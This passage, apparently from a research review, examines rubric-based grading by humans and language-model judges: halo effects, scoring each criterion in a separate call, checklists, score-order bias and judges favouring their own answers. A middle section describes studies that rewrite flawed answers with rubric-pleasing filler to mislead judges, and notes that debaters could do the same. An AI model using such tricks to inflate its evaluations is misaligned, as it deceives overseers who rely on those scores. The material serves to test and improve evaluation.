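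The experiment is weak evidence that the rubric strengthened graders' preference for the polished essay. Everyone graded without the rubric first, so a second reading may have made the 20 mistakes more noticeable, and no comparison group graded the essay twice without the rubric. The experiment used only one essay of each kind, so some peculiarity of the texts could also explain the result. It does show that untrained graders can still prefer a polished essay when the rubric gives mechanics little weight.

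### Training and clearer criteria

Supporters of rubrics can fairly reply that Rezaei and Lovorn tested a rubric used badly. Almost none of the graders had been trained to use it, and some complained that its criteria were too broad. The researchers largely agreed. In a follow-up, *Assessing the Assessment*, Lovorn and Rezaei (2011) gave 55 new and trainee teachers a two-hour workshop on designing and using rubrics and avoiding common biases. The teachers then graded the same two essays with the same rubric, and the researchers report that training made the grading more reliable. They measured reliability by how closely the grades for one essay clustered, so more reliable graders could still have agreed on too high a mark for the polished essay.

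Detailed criteria seem to help as well. In a 2009 study by Knoch, ten experienced raters marked 100 papers with two scales, and were significantly more reliable with the one that described each level in more detail. *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment* (Han and Huang, 2017) summarises this study. It also mentions a 1995 study by Russikoff, in which raters first marked essays by learners of English holistically and paid most attention to the language. When they scored the same essays analytically, they were surprised by how strong the content and organization were. For those raters, separate criteria worked as their supporters hope, drawing attention to strengths the raters had missed because of the clumsy English.

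But training can improve holistic marking just as much. Han and Huang had ten raters at a Turkish university mark 36 argumentative essays holistically and then, three weeks later, analytically, with about 25 minutes of training before each round. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent, the ten raters' combined scores reached 0.88 holistically and 0.87 analytically, and the estimates for a single rater were 0.43 and 0.41. Raters differed more in overall severity when they marked holistically, but this did not make the combined scores less dependable. In two earlier studies by Barkaoui, raters agreed with one another more when they scored holistically. In the larger study, which had 60 raters, however, raters were more consistent with themselves when they scored analytically.

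None of this shows that training removes the halo, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. Every rater in Lai and colleagues' study had trained and passed a test by matching experts' scores at least 80% of the time on two of three sets of essays, yet their halo was still large. Specific descriptions of each score do not always prevent the halo either. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* reviews a study of ten nursing homes in which the rating scales tied each score to examples of behaviour. Independent raters agreed well with one another, but their ratings still showed halo effects and bunched at the lenient end.

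According to Kim, training reduces bias in new raters, but experienced raters tend to keep their own ideas about what matters in good writing whichever scale they use. Rezaei and Lovorn also cite research suggesting that the results of training may not last long.

### The order of the criteria

Raters have to score the criteria in some order, and their first score may influence the next. Eye-tracking research that Kim describes gives one reason to expect this. Winke and Lim found in 2015 that raters looked longest at the leftmost criterion on the scoring sheet and most briefly at the rightmost.

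Kim tested how the order of criteria affects the halo, using 30 argumentative essays about smoking in restaurants, chosen because they were stronger on some criteria than on others. Eleven newly trained Korean raters scored every essay in three rounds, with breaks in between. They saw one criterion at a time and could not go back to change a score. The order was content, organization, vocabulary and language use in one round, the reverse in another, and random in the third.

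The average correlation between criteria was 0.76 in the standard order, 0.79 in reverse and 0.74 in random order. Kim attributes the higher correlations to both fixed orders putting similar criteria next to each other (content beside organization, vocabulary beside language use), so that the first score in each pair brings a similar one to mind. Kim recommends random order, or at least separating similar criteria. The differences are small and come from only eleven raters, so another group could easily produce different results.

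The difference was much larger between these raters and the four experienced teachers who had scored the same essays earlier. The teachers scored one criterion per session and waited at least a week before scoring the next. The correlations between their scores on different criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 and averaged 0.39. Averaging over four raters instead of eleven leaves more random error, which lowers correlations, but both sets of scores were too consistent for this to explain most of the gap. The teachers' experience may explain some of it. They had taught English writing for at least three years, whereas the Korean raters had never used a scale of this kind.

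Scoring in separate passes may still be worthwhile. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, an article on university admissions, cites research in which assessors reduced the halo effect by scoring one component of every application before moving on to the next. The earlier impression had time to fade before an assessor returned to the same applicant. A debate judge could likewise score the evidence in a whole batch of debates before scoring the replies to objections in any of them. But each new pass requires rereading the text, and a text that impressed the judge the first time may well do so again. In Lai and colleagues' study, people who had never scored the other criteria still produced scores that shared a general impression.

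### When a halo does no harm

Scores with a strong halo can still be accurate. Kim cites a 1989 review in which Murphy and Balzer combined the results of earlier studies and found only a weak relationship between the size of the halo and the accuracy of ratings. Halo is most harmful when the separate scores matter, as when a teacher wants to tell a student what to work on. When the scores are used only to rank people by overall performance, halo can even make the ranking more reliable, because every criterion repeats the same judgment.

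A debate judge who only has to name a winner is in much the same position as an examiner ranking candidates, so the source of the overall impression matters more than how much it affects the separate scores. In the debate about whether 2,021 is prime, a judge who had checked side B's multiplication might give B high marks for everything. Those scores would be poor feedback, but the verdict would be correct. If the judge instead gave side A high marks for everything because its page was tidy, the verdict would be wrong.

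## Whether language-model judges keep criteria apart

Human raters remember an essay as they move from one criterion to the next. A language-model judge normally keeps no memory between requests, so a developer can have it score each criterion in a separate request, with no information from the others. This should stop the score on one criterion from influencing the next. It may do less about an impression that the text produces again in every request.

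### One call or a call for each criterion

A developer can have every criterion scored in one call by sending the judge the instructions, the full list of criteria and the text, or both texts if the judging is pairwise. The judge scores the criteria in order, often with a short explanation for each. Because a language model generates each piece of its reply from everything before it, the judge's first three scores are part of its input when it scores the fourth criterion.

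With separate calls, the developer sends the judge one request per criterion. Each request contains the instructions, one criterion and the whole text, so a judge scoring ten criteria reads the text ten times. In each call, the judge sees neither the other criteria nor its scores on them. An ordinary program collects the scores afterwards.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents an earlier score from acting as an anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a related case, in which judges saw a random score presented as the result of an earlier evaluation, and concluded that prior scores compromise a judge's independence. But a judge that sees all the criteria together has less reason to deduct marks for grammar under vocabulary, because the list includes a separate criterion for grammar.

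Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three inexpensive judges make 5,003 criterion judgments on 1,021 texts. Using a separate call for each criterion took 4.9 times as many requests as judging a text's criteria together, but cost only 1.82 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the cost came from the judges' output, which included a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. The cost ratio grew with the number of criteria, and for Gemini it rose from 1.33 with about two per text to 2.47 with ten. Debate transcripts can be much longer than these texts, so rereading them for each criterion would probably add more to the cost.

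Part of the saving from a single call came from the judges writing less reasoning. Luna wrote about half as much when it judged the whole rubric at once, and the other two wrote about a third less.

### Five criteria that behaved like one

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines one-call scoring on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. The judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion, it picks one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". It then considers how much each criterion should count for that question and gives an overall verdict on the same scale. The judge is instructed not to mix criteria or favour longer answers.

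The researchers wanted to know how far the overall verdict follows from the criterion scores, which they call schematic adherence. If *f*₁ to *f*₅ are the five scores and *o* is the overall verdict, they find the weights *b* that best fit the equation

*o* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*f*₁ + *b*₂*f*₂ + *b*₃*f*₃ + *b*₄*f*₄ + *b*₅*f*₅ + error

They also fit a more flexible version that includes squares and products of the scores, and keep whichever version explains more of the variance in *o*. If a judge always set *o* to the average of its five scores, the fit would explain all of the variance.

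| Judge | Unexplained variance without reasoning | Unexplained variance with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not apply the rubric they were given, but the figures probably overstate the problem. The instructions told the judge to weigh the criteria differently for different questions, so a judge that followed them would give correctness more weight in a physics problem than in a poem. Because the equation uses one set of weights for all 500 questions, those differences show up as unexplained variance. DeepSeek's figure is particularly hard to interpret because, in the runs without reasoning, 13% to 21% of its verdicts were unreadable and the researchers recorded them as "no preference".

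Their other measure, psychometric validity, concerns how distinct the criteria are. It is the average of three quantities:

- Cronbach's alpha, which is high when a criterion's scores are consistent from question to question.
- A rescaled cross-loading ratio, which is high when a criterion's scores follow their own underlying factor more closely than any other.
- One minus the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which compares correlations between different criteria with correlations within one criterion. If the ratio is close to 1, the judge's scores barely distinguish the two criteria.

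Feuer and colleagues infer that the five criteria had collapsed into nearly a single score. Their simplest evidence is that the rank correlations between criteria, averaged over the four judges, were above 0.93 for most pairs.

Some of that correlation must be real. The models under comparison ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and GPT-4 should win on nearly every criterion. The rubric also linked the criteria by stating, under both correctness and conciseness, that short answers typically score higher, and by counting typing errors against correctness. A judge could therefore follow the rubric perfectly and still let length and spelling affect its correctness score, which should depend least on such surface features.

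A halo effect cannot explain both main results. If a single impression had determined both the criterion scores and the overall verdict, the scores would have predicted the verdict well, but they did not. The judges seem to have had trouble both separating the criteria and using them to reach a decision.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The models' ratings changed a lot but their ranking hardly did, which the researchers take as evidence that scoring the criteria together in one call had not caused the failures. But a ranking averages hundreds of judgments, so it could stay the same even if the scores for individual answers became more distinct. A debate usually ends in a single verdict, with no such averaging.

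*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives better evidence that using separate calls helps keep criteria apart. Twelve judges each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance examination, giving five criterion scores in one call. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to adjust for essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty, then measured the halo effect as the average correlation between what remained of the five scores. Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut this correlation by about half. Sunkavalli treats the result as exploratory because the test was not in the study's registered plan.

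The same study gives no good reason to think that language models show a stronger halo effect than people. In a first comparison, the judges' halo effect was at or above the range for trained human raters, but the excess disappeared when Sunkavalli compared judges with people who had used the same scoring scheme.

### Answers rewritten to suit the rubric

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for judges' mistakes using ComplexEval, a set of texts that a language model had rewritten to exploit the guidance given to judges. They describe two errors that rubrics can cause. One is the halo effect, which they call "criteria entanglement". The other is "criteria loophole bias", in which a judge relies so heavily on the rubric that it overlooks faults the rubric does not mention.

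To test for entanglement, the researchers had a model improve one quality of a text, such as the flow of a story, and leave the others alone. They counted a rewrite as successful if the judge's score rose by at least a set amount. On creative writing, rewrites succeeded for 19% to 38% of texts, depending on the judge, while scores rose that much for 4% to 19% of unrewritten texts. Rewrites that exploited loosely worded criteria without improving the writing succeeded for 15% to 29%. The entanglement figures are weaker evidence of error because a story that flows better deserves a somewhat higher score.

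Both effects were generally smaller on role-playing dialogues, though two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, remained vulnerable to both kinds of rewrite. Li and colleagues think that entanglement fell because the judge scored each dimension independently, and that loopholes were rarer because the rubric deducted points for specific faults. The dialogues and stories differed in too many ways for the comparison to confirm either explanation.

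Separate scoring had a clearer effect on how many faults judges found. When judges considered all the dimensions of a dialogue together, they reported no more than about 15 faults, even in dialogues with 20. Scoring one dimension at a time removed this limit, but judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. A debate judge looking only for logical errors might likewise report one in a sound argument.

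Another part of ComplexEval bears more directly on whether rhetoric sways judges. Li and colleagues took 1,056 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer, and had a model rewrite the weaker one to suit the rubric. For open questions, the model added trivial but true facts, cautious phrases such as "research suggests", linking words and a few academic synonyms. They told it to keep the original mistakes. The table shows how often each judge's preference was correct.

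| Judge | Original answers, no rubric | Original answers, rubric | Dressed-up answers, no rubric | Dressed-up answers, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.14% | 66.89% | 65.01% | 64.42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.24% | 69.78% | 67.20% | 66.32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.52% | 70.80% | 63.64% | 63.53% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.62% | 70.30% | 68.67% | 66.51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.32% | 72.72% | 71.47% | 69.26% |
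| o4-mini | 73.58% | 74.15% | 71.25% | 71.11% |

The rubric made five of the six judges slightly more accurate on the original answers, but made all six slightly less accurate on the dressed-up ones. Dressing up the answers lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 7.3 points with the rubric and 3.9 points without it.

Most of the differences between judging with and without the rubric are small, and a few could easily be chance. The researchers chose more questions from the subjects where early trials had shown the largest effects. The rewriting also targeted the rubric, so it had less opportunity to mislead a judge that wasn't using one. Targeting the rubric is still a fair test for debate, since a debater who knows the rubric can do the same. The result suggests that a rubric can make surface features more persuasive if they look like evidence that a text has met the criteria.

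### Whether separate calls make judges more accurate

Rao and Callison-Burch compared judging one criterion at a time with judging the whole rubric at once, keeping the wording of the criteria the same. They used nine sets of texts with human labels, including medical conversations, chemistry answers, essays and dialogues. Judging the whole rubric at once changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's.

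Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway, because language models can give different verdicts when the same request is repeated. When Rao and Callison-Burch resent the same whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the texts, 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts changed. The choice of procedure therefore also affected the verdicts, although the two sets of runs were eight days apart and an unannounced model update could have contributed.

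Neither procedure was consistently more accurate. Of 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each set, only four showed a clear difference. Luna and Gemini were about six points more accurate on learners' essays when they saw the whole rubric in a single call. With separate calls, Luna was 5.3 points more accurate on long answers to everyday questions, and Gemini was 4.5 points more accurate on chatbot replies. After the researchers corrected for making 27 comparisons, only the two differences on essays remained clear in their main test.

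Those gains may have little to do with keeping criteria apart. Both judges had marked the essays too harshly, and seeing the whole rubric made them more lenient. Luna's scores rose from 1.28 levels below the human average to 1.05 below, but Luna still matched the human label only about a fifth of the time.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure here because the human labels it relies on may contain a halo effect. On HelpSteer2, the set of chatbot replies, human ratings of correctness correlated at 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. A judge that based every score on one impression could match such labels better than one that assessed each criterion separately. The comparison is good evidence that separate calls do not reliably bring judges closer to human raters, but it does not show whether separate calls make the judges' scores more correct.

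Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, compared a single holistic score with a method that scores each trait in its own call and combines the results. Separate calls improved agreement with human marks for all four models on ASAP 2.0, a set of American school essays, but reduced it for three of the four on a set of summaries.

### Errors from the layout of the rubric

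A rubric also introduces errors unrelated to the quality of the writing. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six openly available models choose from a list of five score descriptions. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored position would pick each one 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked the positions close to equally often.

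Reordering the list of scores changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. When one prompt contained several criteria, their order also affected the scores. Scoring each criterion in a separate call eliminates the effect of criterion order, but each call still lists the scores in some order. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over a few random orders removed most of the problem. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement of ten.

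Chen and colleagues list similar effects from the labels attached to scores and from the score shown beside a reference answer. They also cite a study in which small changes to a rubric's wording altered safety judges' verdicts, regardless of how the model being judged had behaved.

None of this is rhetorical sway, because it comes from the judge's instructions rather than the text. A debater who cannot control the order of the scores cannot exploit it by writing differently. Differences in severity between judges are another error of this kind. Sunkavalli found that the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. That could badly distort a student's grade, but it should largely cancel out in a debate if the same judge scores both sides.

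### A judge's preference for its own writing

It is harder to say whether self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is a response to presentation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied it with criteria that a program can check. Some came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as using no commas, and others from LiveCodeBench, where code either passes a test or fails it. Twelve models wrote answers, then judged their own and one another's.

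The researchers measured how often a judge marked a criterion as satisfied when the answer had failed it. They divided this error rate on the judge's own answers by its average error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and 1.5 means the judge was 50% more likely to make this error on its own answers.

On the coding tests, most judges had a ratio clearly above 1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.78), GPT-OSS-120B (5.97) and GPT-5 (20.15). GPT-5's ratio is less serious than it looks, because 97% of its verdicts were correct and the ratio compares two small error rates. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

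Objective criteria therefore do not guarantee impartial judging. Judges showed slightly more self-preference when they assessed each criterion in a separate call, possibly, as Pombal and colleagues suggest, because a narrow question makes a failure easier to explain away. Taking a majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Self-preference was much stronger in direct pairwise comparisons than in rubric scoring, which is a reason to score the two sides of a debate separately.

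One possible cause of self-preference is familiar style. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models prefer text they find predictable, as their own writing usually is. If so, self-preference is a form of rhetorical sway. But a model may also miss a bug in its own code because it misunderstands the problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging it, which has nothing to do with presentation. Neither cause would favor one side in a debate between two copies of the judge, but if only one debater were a copy, that side could have an unfair advantage.

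### Every call still reads the whole text

Scoring each criterion in a separate call can stop one score from influencing another, but other features of the argument might still sway the judge in every call. Suppose a confident tone adds half a point to a side's score on each of three criteria. The average is then half a point too high, the same error as if the tone had added half a point to a single holistic score.

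If presentation adds *b*ⱼ points to the score on criterion *j*, which has weight *w*ⱼ, then it adds the sum of all the *w*ⱼ*b*ⱼ to the total. Averaging lets positive and negative errors offset each other, but polished writing is likely to raise most of the scores. Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces this effect only if it makes some of the *b*ⱼ smaller, perhaps because a judge with one narrow question examines the evidence more closely.

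Human raters who each scored a single criterion still seemed to share a general impression of the essay, and different language models may do the same. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident mistakes of Jev, a decision model, on criteria with graded scores. Three language-model judges from different companies gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. These mistakes may have had causes other than presentation.

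A more promising approach is to control what the judge reads. Hong and colleagues took a step towards this with RULERS, a system that divides a text into numbered units such as sentences. For each checklist item, the judge must decide whether the quality is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cite the units that support the decision. A program then checks the citations against the text. This makes it harder for a judge to award marks for a source that isn't there, as the human graders of the polished globalization essay did. But the judge still reads the whole text before citing any of it, and the passages it quotes may not justify the score even when the quotations are accurate.

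With GPT-4o on ASAP 2.0, RULERS reached an agreement of 0.71 with human markers, where 1 is perfect. Direct holistic scoring reached 0.44, and scoring each trait in a separate call reached 0.49. RULERS had the advantage of adjusting its scores to match human marks on 200 essays, although Hong and colleagues report that this adjustment does not explain the whole gain. Human marks on these essays rise steeply with length, so a method that agrees with them more closely is not necessarily less influenced by length.

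Hong and colleagues also tested AutoScore, an existing method that extracts the parts of a text relevant to the rubric before it assigns a score. On the same essays, AutoScore agreed with human markers more closely than direct holistic scoring did for two of the four models, and less closely for the other two. They did not vary the polish of the essays in this comparison, so it does not show whether extraction reduces the influence of polish on the scores.

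A direct test would use pairs of arguments with the same evidence but different presentation. One group of judges would read the full texts and score each criterion in a separate call, and another would see only the relevant claims and evidence in plain, uniform wording. The extraction would have worked if the second group's scores depended less on which version was polished. It could fail because whoever extracts the evidence has to read the polished version first and may select too generously from it. Extraction can also lose qualifications or the connection between an objection and its reply. In the debate over whether 2,021 is prime, an extract containing only "thirteen correct divisions" would omit that side A had stopped one prime too early.

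## Replacing graded qualities with questions that can be checked

A judge who reads a whole argument may still resist its polish if each question has a definite answer. Suppose a debater cites a study and the judge has to rate the evidence from one to five. The line between a three and a four is unclear, so a confident tone can easily tip the score. Asking whether the debater's claim appears in the cited passage leaves much less room for impression, because the judge and anyone who doubts the verdict can check the passage.

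The best argument for replacing graded criteria with a checklist of yes-or-no questions is that a checklist works even when the judge likes polished writing, because that judge would have to overlook something obvious to give the wrong answer.

Language-model judges seem to agree with people more often on definite questions. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges matched human experts 78–84% of the time on whether a response addressed the requirements, but 50–66% on the more subjective criterion of "clear execution". In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, judges and experts marked each criterion as present or absent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.61 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.59 between two experts.

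*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared yes-or-no grading with a three-level scale that allowed partial credit. Judges' agreement with people was 0.72–0.76 with two levels and 0.53–0.57 with three. The researchers took this as confirmation that partial credit introduces ambiguity, but having fewer options also makes chance agreement more likely. On the measure they used, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common levels and 0.33 with three, a gap nearly as large as the one they found.

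Graded criteria can also work well. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested replacing one of the human raters marking students' work with a language model. Agreement within the group did not fall for 91 of 103 criteria, and the researchers saw no decrease for the criteria that were not yes-or-no questions.

### Writing and filtering a checklist

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called recursive rubric decomposition. A language model reads the task and eight sample answers, then proposes a first list of rubric items, about seven on average. If more than two of the sample answers pass an item, the model treats it as too broad and splits it into narrower ones.

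Each new item then goes through two filters. One removes items that favour a weak model's answers over a stronger model's, assuming that the stronger model's answers are better. The other removes items that largely repeat existing ones. The process stops after about 15 rejected proposals, usually with around 20 items on the list. The judge answers yes or no to each item for both texts, and the text with the higher weighted total wins.

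The assumption behind the first filter is a weakness if the aim is to reduce the influence of rhetoric. Stronger models probably write more polished answers as well as more correct ones, so an item that rewards polish could easily pass the filter.

Shen and colleagues justify the filters with an upper limit on the probability of a wrong verdict. In simplified form, it is

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−Δ² / 2*V*)

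Δ measures how strongly the items together favour the better text, and *V* is the variance of their combined errors. Adding useful items increases Δ, but items that tend to be wrong together also increase *V*. If *m* items are equally useful and equally weighted, and their errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they are worth only *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent items. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty items are worth about 1.9. If an orderly layout makes a judge too generous on every item, splitting one broad question into twenty may help very little.

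The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the better answer on two benchmarks. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. PPE has about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Method | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Items written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Items written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
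| Full recursive method | 73.3% | 73.7% |

On JudgeBench, the items written from the question alone made GPT-4o less accurate than random guessing. Shen and colleagues think generic items add noise or distract the judge. Ties may also have contributed, since two answers that pass the same items get the same total.

The full method's success depends heavily on the sample answers, half of which came from GPT-4o itself and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. Accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues suggest that a second model's different reasoning leads to better items, but Gemini's answers may also have given GPT-4o the right answer. That help would often be unavailable in debate, where the judge is meant to be weaker than the debaters.

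*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler procedure to rank 16 chatbots on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. For each request, GPT-5.2 saw three strong answers and wrote about 13 yes-or-no items. Three judges then applied the items to the chatbots' answers. The researchers removed items that every chatbot passed or every chatbot failed, and items that the lowest-ranked chatbot passed but the top two failed. They also removed any item whose verdict changed when a judge repeated the evaluation. These filters removed 34.9% of the 12,920 items. A chatbot's score is the percentage of the remaining items that it passes.

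All three judges ranked the 16 chatbots in the same order when they used the filtered checklist. When they gave holistic scores out of ten, the two judges who differed most agreed on only seven of the 16 positions. The holistic method also gives the judge a checklist to read as guidance, so the added detail probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

The filters relied on verdicts from the same judges about the same chatbots, so filtering may have produced some of the agreement. But even before filtering, the judges agreed on at least 14 positions. The holistic rankings were also close, with an average correlation of 0.986, so most of the disagreements must have been small.

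The shared ranking could still be wrong. The judges also agreed less about single verdicts, which matter more in a debate, with at least one of the three disagreeing on about 16% of items.

### A good item for the debate over 2,021

In the invented debate about whether 2,021 is prime, side A's thirteen divisions stop just before 43, the factor that side B uses. A checklist for the debate could include any of these items:

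| Item | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument thorough? | Yes | No |
| Are all the side's calculations correct? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the side show a factor of 2,021 other than 1 and itself, or a remainder for every prime below 45? | No | Yes |

"Is the argument thorough?" is a yes-or-no question, but the judge still has to answer it from an impression. Whether the calculations are correct is easy to check, but both arguments pass, so the question doesn't help the judge choose between them. Splitting it into one question per calculation would be worse, because A would earn thirteen points for its thirteen correct calculations and B would earn only one. A filter for repetitive questions should catch this.

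The last item is much better because it states what would prove either answer. Whoever writes it needs to know how to test whether a number is prime, but not whether 2,021 is prime. The judge can compare A's list with the primes below 45 and find that 43 is missing, even if the list looks tidy.

Few debates have such a clear standard of proof. In a debate about whether a new drug is safe, the judge could check that each cited trial exists and reported the stated result. It would be harder to write a rubric item that settles whether the trials were large enough or included the right patients.

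### More detailed instructions

Many comparisons cannot show whether the checklist format itself helps, because checklist prompts are usually longer and more detailed than the holistic prompts they outperform. A holistic prompt might be only an instruction to choose the better answer, while a checklist includes what a good answer needs. Working through a checklist also makes a model write more before its verdict. A holistic judge with the same guidance and as much space to reason might do just as well.

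*Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy, 2025) reports that its checklist method raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 64% to 77% on reasoning questions and from 72% to 75% on chat. The method also outlines each text and translates it into English before writing the checklist. The model then answers the items it rates most important and picks a winner at its own discretion, so the final decision is still holistic. The gain could come from any of these steps.

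Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, judged long answers to legal questions with criteria that a model had extracted from expert reference answers. The criteria covered whether an answer's claims were accurate and relevant, and whether it included the required points. The resulting scores correlated with legal experts' judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.35 when a language model gave a single score. The improvement is large, but the criteria contained a lot of information about what a good answer should say.

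More detail can also make a judge worse. Kucia and colleagues found that short prompts based on keywords generally worked better than longer rubric-style prompts for scoring several qualities of an essay. Chen and colleagues cite research in which detailed rubrics helped judges on reasoning tasks but hurt them on coding tasks when some criteria were irrelevant. When a checklist does poorly, its wording or length may therefore be the cause.

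### Stated claims and missing ones

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, matched the level of detail in the prompts. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, then decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partly supported.

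Zhang compared four methods. The first split the answer into separate claims and checked each against the reference. The second split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each one. The third did both, and the fourth gave a holistic verdict guided by a rubric. Each method took one call. The table shows accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts.

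| Judge | Answer broken up | Holistic | Reference broken up | Both broken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.75% | 85.00% | 97.50% | 90.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50% | 72.00% | 93.25% | 80.25% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00% | 69.75% | 86.75% | 75.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50% | 81.00% | – | – |

Breaking up the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the holistic verdict, while breaking up the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate. The difference came mostly from incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of them when it broke up the answer, 46.5% when it judged holistically, and 87% when it broke up the reference.

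One question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began. The answer gave the official start, 28 July 1923, but omitted the reference's later date for the arch. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the answer into parts, it found nothing false and rated the answer fully supported. The holistic method and the method that split up the reference both caught the omission.

The prompts were not perfectly matched, because the holistic one mentioned completeness and the main prompt for breaking up the answer did not. In a smaller test with 50 answers, Zhang added completeness to that prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with the revised prompt, compared with 88–94% for three versions of the holistic prompt.

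Breaking up the answer worked better on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions. It was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than the holistic verdict, although the advantage was statistically clear for only two of the four judges. The wrong answers in this set contradict the reference, so a judge can find the error by checking their claims. For example, one answer was that people have to drive on the right, but according to the reference, this depends on the country. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly rejected this answer after breaking it up, but called it partly supported in its holistic verdict.

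Checking every claim in an argument can therefore expose false statements without revealing what the argument leaves out. Checking each of A's divisions would not show the judge that A never tested 43. For that, the judge would also need a list of what a complete proof requires.

The results depend on how Zhang made the labels. The fully supported answers were exact copies of the reference, and the incomplete ASQA answers contained the first half of the expected points. Breaking up the reference is almost the same test that defines those labels, so the method's high accuracy does not show that it would judge factual correctness well.

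Zhang also labelled 60 answers from the three sets by hand, using a looser standard, and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine of them. For example, one answer gave the correct date for the ratification of the 13th Amendment but left out when Congress had passed it, which the reference included. Zhang counted the answer as fully supported because what it said was correct. With the hand labels, breaking up the answer was the most accurate of the three methods and breaking up the reference was the least. The differences were small and the labels came from one person, but the ranking depends on whether omissions count as errors.

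A debate judge has no reference answer, but the opposing speech can partly take its place. For example, B's multiplication immediately shows the gap in A's argument. But if the judge penalizes every omission an opponent mentions, the opponent has a reason to list trivial ones, so a useful rubric item would need to specify which omissions could change the answer.

### Comparisons with a single score

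Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, tested five ways of using language models to mark texts:

- The single-rubric method puts the whole scoring guide in one prompt and returns one score.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the scoring guide in more detail first.
- The list-of-items method answers a yes-or-no question in each call and adds up the results.
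- Criteria decomposition scores several graded criteria and combines them with weights.
- Prompt optimization uses a program called DSPy to search for instructions that reduce errors on artificial examples.

The report recommends the single rubric as the default. Its main result is that this method reduced average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker grading models, rather than with checklists. Its closest test of a checklist compares the single-rubric method with the list-of-items method. The table gives their average errors, as a share of the scoring scale, on two sets of expert-marked work. BioTAQ has 48 long answers to biology questions, and TwistDNA has logs of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences.

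| Judge | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
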